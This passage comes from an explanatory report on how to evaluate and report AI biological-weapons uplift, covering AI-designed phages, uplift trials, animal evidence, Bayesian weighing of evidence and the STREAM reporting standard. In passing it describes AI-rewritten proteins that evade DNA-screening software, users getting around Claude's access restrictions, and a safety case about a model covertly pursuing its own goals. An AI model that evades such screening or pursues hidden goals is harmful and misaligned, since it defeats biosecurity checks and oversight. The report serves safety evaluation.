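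The phage result is even weaker evidence about viruses that infect people. The team could quickly test hundreds of designs by checking whether bacteria stopped growing, but no such quick test exists for whether a virus would spread between people. The working phages were also 93% to 99% similar to known ones. *From prompts to genomes* warns that a genome that looks realistic may not work, and that similarity to known genomes becomes a poorer guide to how a design will behave the further the design departs from nature.

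The developers of Evo left viruses that infect plants, animals and people out of its training data, and King and colleagues report that this kept Evo 2 from designing such viruses. This finding is reassuring about Evo 2 as released, but not about AI in general. Pappas notes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that the model is open-source and others have already trained it for new tasks. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that nobody knows whether a model would need data on a particular dangerous virus or could extrapolate from others, or how quickly partial success would turn into full ability.

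An accurate one-sentence summary is that AI helped specialists design working genomes for a small bacterial virus, most of them close to natural ones. The evidence falls far short of showing that AI can now design pandemic viruses. It also doesn't show that AI can design only harmless viruses, because the team, with good reason, didn't try to design harmful ones.

### When a predicted protein does not work

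An experiment can show whether a phage grows, but many tests of AI protein design stop at a computer's prediction. Researchers showed earlier that AI tools could rewrite the sequences of worrying proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software might miss them. The software has since improved, but this first study involved no laboratory work, so nobody knew whether the rewritten proteins would work.

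In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made AI-rewritten versions of harmless stand-in proteins and measured their activity. Some rewritten proteins lost their activity even though their predicted structures were close to the original. The researchers concluded that the tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. Comparing predicted structures can therefore, at best, rule out proteins that are unlikely to work, but it can't confirm that the others will.

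This conclusion applies to AI systems from a particular period. The published abstract refers to "current" systems, whereas the preprint specifies common models in use in early 2024, when the work began. The preprint's wording is better because a reader in late 2026 could easily take "current" to include tools that the researchers never tested.

The finding matters for newer tests such as SecureBio's *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026). An AI agent uses specialised biology models to modify a viral protein and picks the most promising versions, which a program then scores. SecureBio designed the test this way to avoid needing human graders, and it withholds the name of the virus and the scoring method for safety. A high score shows that the agent can operate the design tools and produce versions that the program rates highly, but the 2025 results are a reason not to assume that the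 proteins would do what the program predicts.

### Three successes in three runs

Another SecureBio test, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), gave AI agents three computer tasks related to assembling DNA, including writing code for a liquid-handling robot. In mid-2025 the team tried the robot task in a laboratory, using a real robot and OpenAI's o4-mini model. In all three runs the robot joined the pieces of DNA correctly, which the team confirmed by sequencing the product.

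A model that succeeds in three out of three trials could have a true success rate well below 100%. If the true rate were 29%, the chance of three successes in a row would be 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29, or about 2.5%, which is the conventional cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 29% to 100%. By the same arithmetic, a model that fails all three trials might still succeed up to 71% of the time, so three failures are very weak evidence of safety.

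| Number of runs | If every run succeeds, the true rate is at least | If every run fails, the true rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 71% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 36 | 90% | 10% |

These limits account only for chance, and they are valid only if the runs are independent. Three runs with the same robot, materials and assistant are weak evidence of what would happen in another laboratory.

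Testing steps separately can provide statistical evidence as strong as testing the whole process. Suppose a process has ten independent steps and an evaluator tests each one three times without a failure. The chance of that result is the same as the chance of three complete runs succeeding, so the lower limit on the success rate for the whole process is again 29%. But this works only if the evaluator has tested every step and the output of each is good enough for the next. If one step is untested, the lower limit falls to zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks do not cover the whole path to a hazardous sequence.

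The amount of human help also affects how to interpret the three runs. A human assistant gave o4-mini the instructions from a commercial kit, photographs of the robot and the positions of the materials. When the code would not run, the assistant passed the error message to the model, and the model usually fixed the fault at the first attempt. The materials included the kit supplier's own test DNA, so the model did not have to design anything. The experiment had no comparison group, such as novices following the same instructions without AI, so it shows that the model could do the task but not how much it would help anyone.

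The model did better with the real robot than in simulation, where it did not always check its own code. Liu and colleagues think repeated correction in the laboratory explains the difference. A simulated laboratory can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* calls the tests a narrow slice of what an attacker would need and says they do not show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop. The paper is less careful and concludes that agents able to do such tasks at an expert level are reducing the expertise needed for misuse, even though its experts may have done badly partly because they had to write code instead of using their normal design software.

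### What animals can stand in for

Unlike cells in a dish, an animal has lungs, an immune system and some way of passing on an infection, so animal experiments can show whether a virus would make an animal ill or spread to others, which cell experiments cannot. Animal experiments can show that an agent infects a species, spreads within it or kills it, but each of these findings needs its own evidence.

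Results from laboratory and animal experiments do not automatically carry over to people. A virus needs to attach to particular molecules on the surface of cells, and these differ between species. Mice do not naturally catch many strains of human influenza and rarely pass the virus on, according to *Comparative Pathology of Animal Models for Influenza A Virus Infection*, so a virus that fails to spread among mice might still spread among people. Ferrets are a better choice because they catch most influenza A viruses without the virus first being adapted to them, and the molecules it attaches to are distributed through their airways much as in ours. Even so, *Viral factors in influenza pandemic risk assessment* describes the ferret as "not a true substitute for humans".

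Scientists had relied on ferrets for years when *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* noted in 2015 that nobody had yet quantified how well transmission in ferrets predicts transmission in humans. Laboratories also run the experiments differently and get different results, so *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments* (Belser, Barclay and colleagues, 2018) proposed common experimental conditions. *Robustness of the Ferret Model for Influenza Risk Assessment Studies* notes that public health agencies assess how easily a virus could spread among people separately from how severe the disease would be, a distinction that is also useful for AI reports.

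### The H5N1 dispute

Much of the dispute over H5N1 bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 came from confusing these two questions. This is probably the best-known case of a laboratory reporting a dangerous result from animals and then having to explain it again.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. The conference newspaper quoted him as saying that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he told *Science* that it was probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. Natural H5N1 had killed nearly 60% of people with confirmed infections, so readers could easily imagine a virus that spread like ordinary flu and killed most of its victims. *The New York Times* called the laboratory strain a "doomsday virus", and ABC News reported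 in February 2012 that airborne infection had killed all 40 exposed ferrets.

By then the US government's biosecurity advisory board had asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of Fouchier's paper and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka. Kawaoka responded in January that the virus in his study spread among ferrets but did not kill them (CIDRAP News, *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal*, 2012).

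Fouchier gave the figures for the first study at a public meeting on 29 February. Cohen (2012), in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, reports that the virus had spread through the air to three of four ferrets, and in a second round to two of two. It reproduced more slowly than seasonal flu and reached lower levels. Of eight ferrets infected through the nose, one became severely ill and none died. Ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not become severely ill. But six others died after the researchers put very high doses directly into their lungs. Someone who left out the dose and route could truthfully have called the virus either lethal or non-lethal.

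The samples were also small. No deaths among eight animals is compatible with a true death rate of up to 37%, and spread to three of four is compatible with a true transmission rate of about 19% to 99%. This uncertainty affected the reassuring and alarming claims alike. Fouchier also argued that most people would have some protection from past seasonal flu, because ferrets previously infected with seasonal flu did not become severely ill with H5N1. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, replied that nothing beyond the animal experiments supported this and that much real-world evidence contradicted it.

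The clarification did not end the dispute. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both studies, said it was mostly a matter of understanding the old data clearly. *Science* contacted seven of the 23 board members, who all said that at first sight the clarification did not change their views. One explained that the concern was a virus able to spread between mammals, a finding nobody had withdrawn. At the end of March, the board supported publication after seeing revised papers and hearing more evidence. Fouchier's revision contained no new data but made clear that the airborne virus did not kill ferrets, and the board's acting chair suspected that the original would have been turned down again. *Science* published the full study in June. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier study reveals changes enabling airborne spread of H5N1* (2012) describes it as including details that many experts had wanted to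 suppress.

### When other fields accept animal evidence

Under its Animal Rule, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a treatment for severe poisoning, infection or radiation exposure based on animal studies of whether it works. FDA's *Animal Rule Summary* limits this to cases where researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers, field trials after an accident or attack are not feasible, and no other route to approval is available. The manufacturer still has to show that the product is safe in people.

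The animal studies have to meet four main conditions:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the treatment prevents it.
- The effect appears in more than one species, or in one species that is known to predict the human response well. In the second case, an FDA *Concept Paper* generally expects more than one study.
- The study measures something that matters to patients, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness, as FDA explains.
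- The data allow researchers to work out an effective dose for people.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) instead grades the strength of evidence that something can cause cancer, regardless of how much cancer it causes. Group 1 means "carcinogenic to humans", Group 2A "probably", Group 2B "possibly" and Group 3 "not classifiable". Convincing animal evidence usually puts a substance in Group 2B if there is little other evidence. The substance can move up to Group 2A if strong evidence shows that the same mechanism operates in human cells, and to Group 1 if that evidence comes from exposed people. If strong evidence shows that the mechanism does not operate in people, a substance can be in Group 3 even though it causes tumours in animals.

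Both the Animal Rule and IARC treat animal results as partial evidence about people and specify what other evidence would strengthen them. An AI evaluator could do the same by writing "possible in people, on animal evidence alone" and naming the missing evidence. Neither system fits AI capabilities exactly, because the Animal Rule concerns the benefits of a treatment and IARC studies substances that already exist.

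The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010 and substantially revised in 2020, cover how animal studies should be reported. Their ten essential items include the number of animals, the reasons for excluding any, how researchers assigned animals to groups, and whether the people measuring the results knew which group was which. A study can report all ten and still be a poor guide to human disease, but readers will have the details they need to judge it.

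### What an AI capability report should state

Published evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities do not appear to use animal results. The tests that Anthropic, OpenAI and SecureBio describe involve computers, written plans or harmless laboratory work. A developer could still use animal evidence indirectly, for example by citing an AI-designed medicine that worked in mice as a sign of general skill in biological design. Its report would need to include the details missing from the first accounts of the H5N1 work and explain what the AI itself did. The wording below is for an invented study of an AI-designed vaccine.

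| What to state | Why readers need it | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Responses differ between species | "We used one strain of laboratory mouse. We have no results from other species or from people." |
| Dose and route | They can change the result completely | "Each mouse received one 5-microgram injection into muscle." |
| Comparison group | It shows what would have happened without the AI's design | "A second group received the existing vaccine, and a third received salt water." |
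| Number of animals | Small groups leave wide intervals | "Nine of ten mice responded to the AI's design and seven of ten to the existing vaccine. We excluded none." |
| The AI's contribution | People may have done the difficult parts | "The model proposed 40 designs. Two biologists chose five to test, and we report the best." |

With ten mice per group, this study could not show that the AI's design was better than the existing vaccine. Readers would know only from the last row that the researchers chose this design from five after seeing the results. That weakens the evidence further, because the best of five designs will tend to look better than it really is.

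The same headings are useful when there are no animals. For the phage study, the species would be the eight strains of *E. coli* tested. The phages stopped growth in only two, which is good evidence of a narrow host range among those eight strains but no evidence about other bacteria. The AI's contribution to another result needs careful description. A mixture of the AI-designed phages and ΦX174 overcame two bacterial strains that resisted ΦX174, while a mixture of natural phages failed. The successful phages had combined parts of two or three AI designs and acquired one or two further mutations. They were therefore partly a product of natural selection, although 14 of the 15 relevant protein changes came from Evo.

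### Whether to run the dangerous experiment

It would usually be wrong for an evaluator to settle an ambiguous result by building the suspect design and testing it in animals, even in a secure laboratory. If the model does have the dangerous ability, the experiment would confirm it by creating the thing everyone hoped to prevent. The risk of an accident or theft would fall on people who had not agreed to it, and the animals would suffer. An attacker could also learn from the published result which designs work.

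The experiment might not settle the question. The evaluator would keep the safeguards if the animals died, and would still need to keep them if the animals stayed healthy, because the agent might still harm people. An experiment is not worth a serious risk if its likely results all lead to the same decision.

The best argument for a dramatic experiment is probably that governments often do nothing until the danger is undeniable. Berke told Pappas that US lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" of biological capabilities before they act. But this argument would justify endangering the public to persuade politicians, and the phage study has already shown, without endangering people, that AI can design a working virus. Doni Bloomfield, a biosecurity specialist at Fordham University, urged great caution about extending such work to viruses that infect more complex life, and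 opposed doing so now without safeguards.

Some dangerous research has a justification separate from AI evaluation. Supporters of publishing the H5N1 studies argued that knowing which mutations matter could help scientists develop defences and stop a pandemic early. A safety board can weigh that benefit against the risk, but clarifying an AI company's test results adds very little to the benefit. King and colleagues advise teams designing whole genomes to consult safety and security specialists throughout a project. For an AI evaluation, this consultation should include asking at the start whether the answer would change any decision.

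To learn more with less risk, evaluators can test additional harmless proteins, repeat a harmless step until the uncertainty interval is narrow enough to be useful, or ask a model to predict the results of experiments that laboratories have run but not published. If the answer is still unclear, the developer can apply the stronger safeguards and report that the question is unresolved.

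## Combining evidence that points in different directions

By the end of testing, an evaluator may have benchmark results in which the model outscores experts, a trial that found no clear effect, and some worrying reports of real use. The decision about safeguards requires a single judgement based on all of this evidence, with an honest statement of how confident the evaluator is in it.

### What the uplift trials show together

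A mid-2026 literature review collected studies that compared people using a language model with people working without one. It included preprints and developers' own model reports, and found 20 relevant papers and 11 uplift trials in biology. The search was not systematic, so it may have missed some. The 11 trials come from nine separate studies, because the review's table lists one RAND study and one OpenAI study twice, as each tested people with different levels of experience.

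Grouping the results by type of work removes most of the apparent conflict. The review marked only two results as statistically significant, and both came from work on a computer. One was the fourfold gain in novices' accuracy on biology tasks. The other was an Anthropic trial in which PhD-level biologists' plans scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. The only wet-lab studies the review found were the Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot, and neither showed a clear effect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with large gains in access to information but low and uncertain gains across the whole process.

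The review found no wet-lab trials with experts, or even with people who had some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that specialists will gain mainly speed and breadth, and that scientists from neighbouring fields will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, but these predictions have not been tested in trials.

Nine non-significant results against two significant ones do not show that AI rarely helps. If AI did help and every trial had 36% power, nearly two in three would still produce non-significant results. Reviews can also introduce errors. This one calls the cell-culture gain in the Active Site trial significant, but it was significant only among people who attended regularly.

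In a later Amazon study, two measures from the same trial suggested different levels of danger. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked people with little technical training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some worked with a model from the start, some worked without one, and some used it only to revise a plan they had already written. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in the AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons. Reporting only the expert-level ratings would make the model sound much more dangerous than reporting only the uplift.

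### A worked example

Evaluators can use Bayes' rule to combine results of different strengths. For each result, they estimate how likely it would be if the model gives meaningful uplift, and how likely it would be if the model does not. They divide the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then multiply the existing odds of meaningful uplift by this ratio to get the new odds.

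The example below uses the Active Site trial's 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and the usual 5% false-positive rate. The other figures are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of this result if the model gives uplift | Chance if it does not | Chance of uplift afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | – | 20% |
| The model passes a benchmark | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| A trial finds no significant effect | 64% | 95% | 21% |

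In an imaginary set of 1,000 models, 200 give meaningful uplift and 800 do not. The benchmark is one that 190 of the 200 and 480 of the 800 pass, so 28% of the models that pass give uplift. About 122 of those 190 models and 456 of those 480 then show no significant effect in the trial, so 21% of the models with both results give uplift.

After a benchmark and an eight-week trial, the evaluator's estimate is almost back to its starting value. Neither result was strong evidence, because most harmless models also pass the benchmark and the trial would probably have missed a real effect. A null result from a trial with 90% power would have lowered the estimate from 28% to 4%.

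The answer also depends on how large an effect counts as meaningful. The Active Site trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds. If only a tripling counted as meaningful and the other figures stayed the same, the trial's null result would lower the estimate to 10%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. This result favours a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favours a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. A clean result can therefore be almost worthless as evidence about rare failures even when it is strong evidence about common ones.

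Evaluators should also check how much their answer depends on guesses. In the worked example, someone who started at 10% would end at about 11%, and someone who started at 40% at about 42%, so the results would leave them about as far apart as before. Varying the starting estimate between 10% and 40%, and the pass rate for harmless models between 40% and 90%, gives final answers from 7% to 52%. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests reporting a range like this when a single figure would hide the assessor's uncertainty.

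### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each result adds independent information. If the model passes five benchmarks like the one above, treating the passes as independent would raise the estimate from 20% to 71%. But METR (2026) notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated, even across different subjects, so a model that passes one will often pass the others whether or not it would help an attacker.

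For each extra benchmark, the evaluator should estimate how likely a model that passed the earlier ones is to pass this one too. If that probability is 98% for models that give uplift and 95% for those that don't, a second pass raises the estimated probability of uplift from 28% to only 29%.

An evaluator can also easily count one trial twice by treating related outcomes as independent evidence. The Active Site completion counts (four people with AI, five without) are about 2.4 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the odds of completion. Using these counts, rather than only the lack of statistical significance, would lower the estimate from 28% to about 14%. The cell-culture results favour an effect, but they come from the same people, and completing the core tasks required success at cell culture. An evaluator should choose one outcome in advance or analyse all the tasks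 together, as Hong and colleagues did in their pooled model.

Formally weighing evidence has limits even when evaluators are careful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Two reviewers assessed how strongly each piece of evidence supported the argument, but gave no point estimates because the evidence overlapped. They valued the process because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but did not find the outputs directly useful. An evaluator can likewise use a Bayesian calculation to find weak assumptions without treating the resulting 21% as a measurement.

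### What observed misuse adds

Reports of real use can show what people attempt outside a test. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Three involved viruses (chikungunya, bird flu and the family that includes smallpox), and the other two involved venoms and toxins.

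The cases are good evidence that people attempt such work. The users got around restrictions on where Claude is available, and some obscured what they were working on. Anthropic separately checked 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses.

The cases are much weaker evidence about intent. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and all five projects could have had legitimate purposes. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The users' evasion could reflect a wish for secrecy or a desire for the best available tools.

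The cases also do not show that anyone succeeded in making something dangerous. The bird flu project was at a very early stage. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic inferred from later documents that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal, but this is not evidence of a weapon.

Claude's contribution is also hard to measure. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher, who used some of the company's weakest models, got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the smallpox-family case, the newer Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. That probably saved time, but there was no comparison group to show how long the researcher would have taken without it, or whether the research would have gone any differently.

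The five cases cannot show how common such use is, because the company chose notable examples and can report only what it detects. None of the five involved its most capable models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes AI incident reports as too scarce for robust quantitative analysis and notes that they may reveal little about newer models.

In the worked example, the reports should change the estimate very little, because scientists would use a convenient writing assistant whether or not it gave them meaningful uplift. If such reports were 90% likely with uplift and 80% likely without it, they would raise the estimate from 21% to 23%. The reports are more useful for estimating how many skilled people might try to use a model and how well safeguards work. Anthropic's filters blocked the original chikungunya requests, but the venom and toxin work went ahead largely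 unimpeded because the filters were not designed to stop it.

### How forecasters responded to the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry and colleagues report that the virologists' median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete Active Site's core tasks were 30% without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, much closer to the results, though they too expected AI to help. These groups were small, so the study is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology.

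The researchers also asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. This modest change seems reasonable, since the result was surprising but the trial had little statistical power.

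The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1% in the first survey, a 200-fold difference, and the range was notably narrower in the second. Some of this narrowing may reflect respondents moving towards the group, since they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results. Respondents had also already taken the trial into account in the revised 0.2%, so an evaluator who lowered that figure because of the trial would count the trial twice.

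The survey also helps with planning, because respondents said how they would react to results that nobody had yet seen. If a repeat trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double it. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a similar epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two surveys asked different people about different conditions, so the figures do not prove that experts give more weight to benchmarks than to trials.

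### Reporting disagreement without averaging it away

Suppose five reviewers put the chance of meaningful uplift at 5%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 70%. The average is 30%, which is not close to anyone's view. The median is 10%, which hides the two reviewers who think uplift is more likely than not. A report should give all five estimates, or at least the range and how they cluster, and explain the disagreement. For example:

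"Three reviewers estimated 5% to 10% because novices in the trial did no better with AI. Two estimated 60% and 70% because they expect attackers to practise for much longer than eight weeks. A trial with experienced AI users would help resolve this disagreement."

The report should also say whether the disagreement affects the decision. If the developer adds safeguards whenever the chance of uplift is 3% or more, all five estimates lead to the same action. If the threshold is 20%, the action depends on whose reasoning the developer's leaders accept, and they should explain their choice.

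Evaluators should collect each reviewer's estimate before the reviewers discuss them. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument each read it and listed their concerns independently before working as a group. A second round of estimates after discussion can correct misunderstandings, but the report should include both rounds so readers can see how much the estimates changed.

### Stating likelihood and confidence

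Likelihood is how probable it is that a claim is true, and confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. A 20% estimate could come from many large trials or from one person's guess. One good study could change the guess greatly, so that study may be worth running. Combining likelihood and confidence also causes misunderstandings, since "We have low confidence that the model is dangerous" could mean that the model is probably safe or that the evidence is poor.

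Three established systems handle conflicting evidence in different ways. GRADE rates the evidence behind medical guidelines. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has standard terms for its scientific assessments, and US intelligence agencies follow a directive called ICD 203.

| System | Likelihood | Confidence | What confidence depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | No set of terms; reports the estimated effect and its interval | High, moderate, low or very low certainty | Study design, bias, consistency, precision and relevance to the question |
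| IPCC | Standard terms; "unlikely" means 0–33% and "likely" means 66–100% | Five levels, from very low to very high | The quality and amount of evidence, and how far experts agree |
| ICD 203 | Seven bands; "unlikely" means 20–45% and "likely" means 55–80% | Usually high, moderate or low | The sources, the gaps in them and the assumptions behind the judgement |

GRADE is the best of the three for assessing a body of trials. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and loses levels for specific faults. The Active Site evidence would lose at least one level for its wide interval and probably another because it comes from older models and harmless tasks. But GRADE does not produce a probability that a model is dangerous.

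The IPCC's system is useful for large expert panels because it accounts for agreement as well as evidence. However, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which tests language models on IPCC statements, notes that the panel's final reports largely exclude findings with very low confidence. An AI evaluator could not safely exclude such findings, because a poorly understood danger may still require safeguards.

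ICD 203 is the best fit for a single judgement based on mixed evidence. It tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which prevents the misunderstanding above. Evaluators should name the system they use and give the number, because the same word can cover different probabilities in different systems. A 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's terms.

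In the worked example, 21% is just inside ICD 203's "unlikely" band. At 19% it would be "very unlikely", although nothing important would have changed. "Unlikely" may also sound more reassuring than it should, since a one-in-five chance of helping someone cause mass deaths is a serious risk. A report could say:

"We think it is unlikely (about a 20% probability) that this model gives novices meaningful uplift in laboratory work. We have low confidence in this judgement because the benchmark and the trial provide almost equally strong evidence in opposite directions, reports of real use add little, and the probability ranges from 7% to 52% under plausible assumptions. We are keeping the stronger safeguards while we run a larger trial."

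## Writing the evaluation report

If a developer reports a 20% chance of meaningful uplift and low confidence in that figure, outsiders can check the judgement only if they can see how the evaluators reached it. Seemingly minor details matter much more when a result is ambiguous than when it is clear, because a different question format or a few refusals could change the conclusion in either direction.

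### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum level and one point for meeting its full level.

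| Group (number of criteria) | Minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The ability measured and the threat it bears on; whether a score could be strong evidence either way; one sample question and answer | The scores that would rule the danger in or out, and whether evaluators chose them beforehand; whether the sample is typical |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number and format of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably | How evaluators chose any subset of questions; quality checks; a statistic for agreement between graders |
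| Elicitation (3) | Model version; active safeguards and any attempts to bypass them; a list of prompting methods and tools | How the tested version differs from the released one; effort spent on bypassing safeguards; detailed methods and computing limits |
| Model performance (3) | Scores with a measure of uncertainty; results under other conditions, or a statement that there are none | Number of runs; reasons for the choice of statistics |
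| Baseline (5) | Human participants' number, qualifications, scores, time and resources; or a reason for having none, with another point of comparison | Recruitment, incentives and margin of error; differences between the human test and the model's |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and resulting action; what evidence would have changed it; likely near-term improvement; time staff had to consider the results; whether there was notable disagreement | The weight of each test; whether evaluators registered their interpretation beforehand; what the disagreement was and how the company handled it |

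Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so a single test usually has to meet at most 23. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies. A list of the criteria a report doesn't meet is therefore more useful than its total score. A report could meet 22 of 23 criteria and leave out the margin of error, which may be the only detail showing that a result is ambiguous.

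The difference between the two levels matters most for results near a threshold. At the minimum level, a developer can state that a low score would be good evidence of safety. For full credit, it has to specify how low. In STREAM's invented example, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test rules out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, while a higher score is only minor evidence of the ability and means more testing is needed. Without those ranges, a reader who saw a score of 62% would not know that the evaluators considered the question open.

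STREAM also asks developers to report disagreement. In another invented example, three of eight safety staff object to a "medium risk" rating, each for a different reason. An outside panel backs the rating by two votes to one, and the company keeps the rating but moves the next evaluation earlier. If the report gave only the final rating, readers would not know how close the decision was.

STREAM deliberately assesses only the quality of the reporting, not the test or the developer's interpretation of the results. A report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it discloses enough for readers to see the flaws, so a high STREAM score does not mean that a model is safe. The information also has to be in the model report itself. For example, a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

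STREAM does not fully cover uplift trials either, but an appendix gives preliminary advice from people who have run them. They suggest stating how a trial's length and its use of harmless substitutes limit the conclusions. Many of them also doubt that written plans are a realistic proxy. The guidelines for randomised trials discussed earlier are more useful for the statistics.

STREAM asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and its examples concern evidence that would have raised the risk rating. A developer that makes a precautionary classification should also state what evidence would lower the rating. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the classification is a temporary response to uncertainty or a settled finding.

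### How model reports compare with the standard

In October 2025, three of STREAM's designers used it to grade the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard did. For most tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately, then resolved any disagreements with the third analyst's help. They sent their findings to the companies for comment.

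*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that, for 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full, and that eight of these were fully met by at least one report. The documentation of individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Documentation also varied within the o3 report, where one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. Companies could therefore improve their reports considerably by copying one another's reporting practices.

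Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Readers need both to judge whether a model is clearly better than human experts.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved but not how capable it was. When analysts added human scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The analysts disclosed that their comparison was also flawed because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

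A change of format can also produce a misleading null result. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended all-or-nothing format, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling. OpenAI did name the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but readers had no warning that the format might hide an improvement.

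Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports, including those for sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without a sample from Anthropic's private set of 33 bioweapons questions, for example, readers cannot tell whether the questions test recall of facts or the ability to plan. A developer can remove the name of a pathogen from a sample and still show how hard the question is, and publishing one question poses little risk of contaminating later models' training data.

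Some 2026 reports are better on these points. In 2025, OpenAI used its indicative thresholds internally, and the analysts suggested that it publish them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives thresholds alongside the biology scores and shows how the scores change when refusals count as correct. The explanations are still incomplete. OpenAI gave no reason for suspecting saturation at a score of 48%, and Anthropic has not yet settled which evaluations determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

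These examples show progress on particular criteria, but only a new grading could show whether reports have improved overall. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) applied a monitoring tool to 101,843 published results from 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in reporting, though the results came from AI benchmarks of every kind, not only tests of dangerous capabilities.

### What other guidance says about inconclusive results

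In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft called NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff. The NIST centre that produced the draft was then called CAISI and is now called CAISSI.

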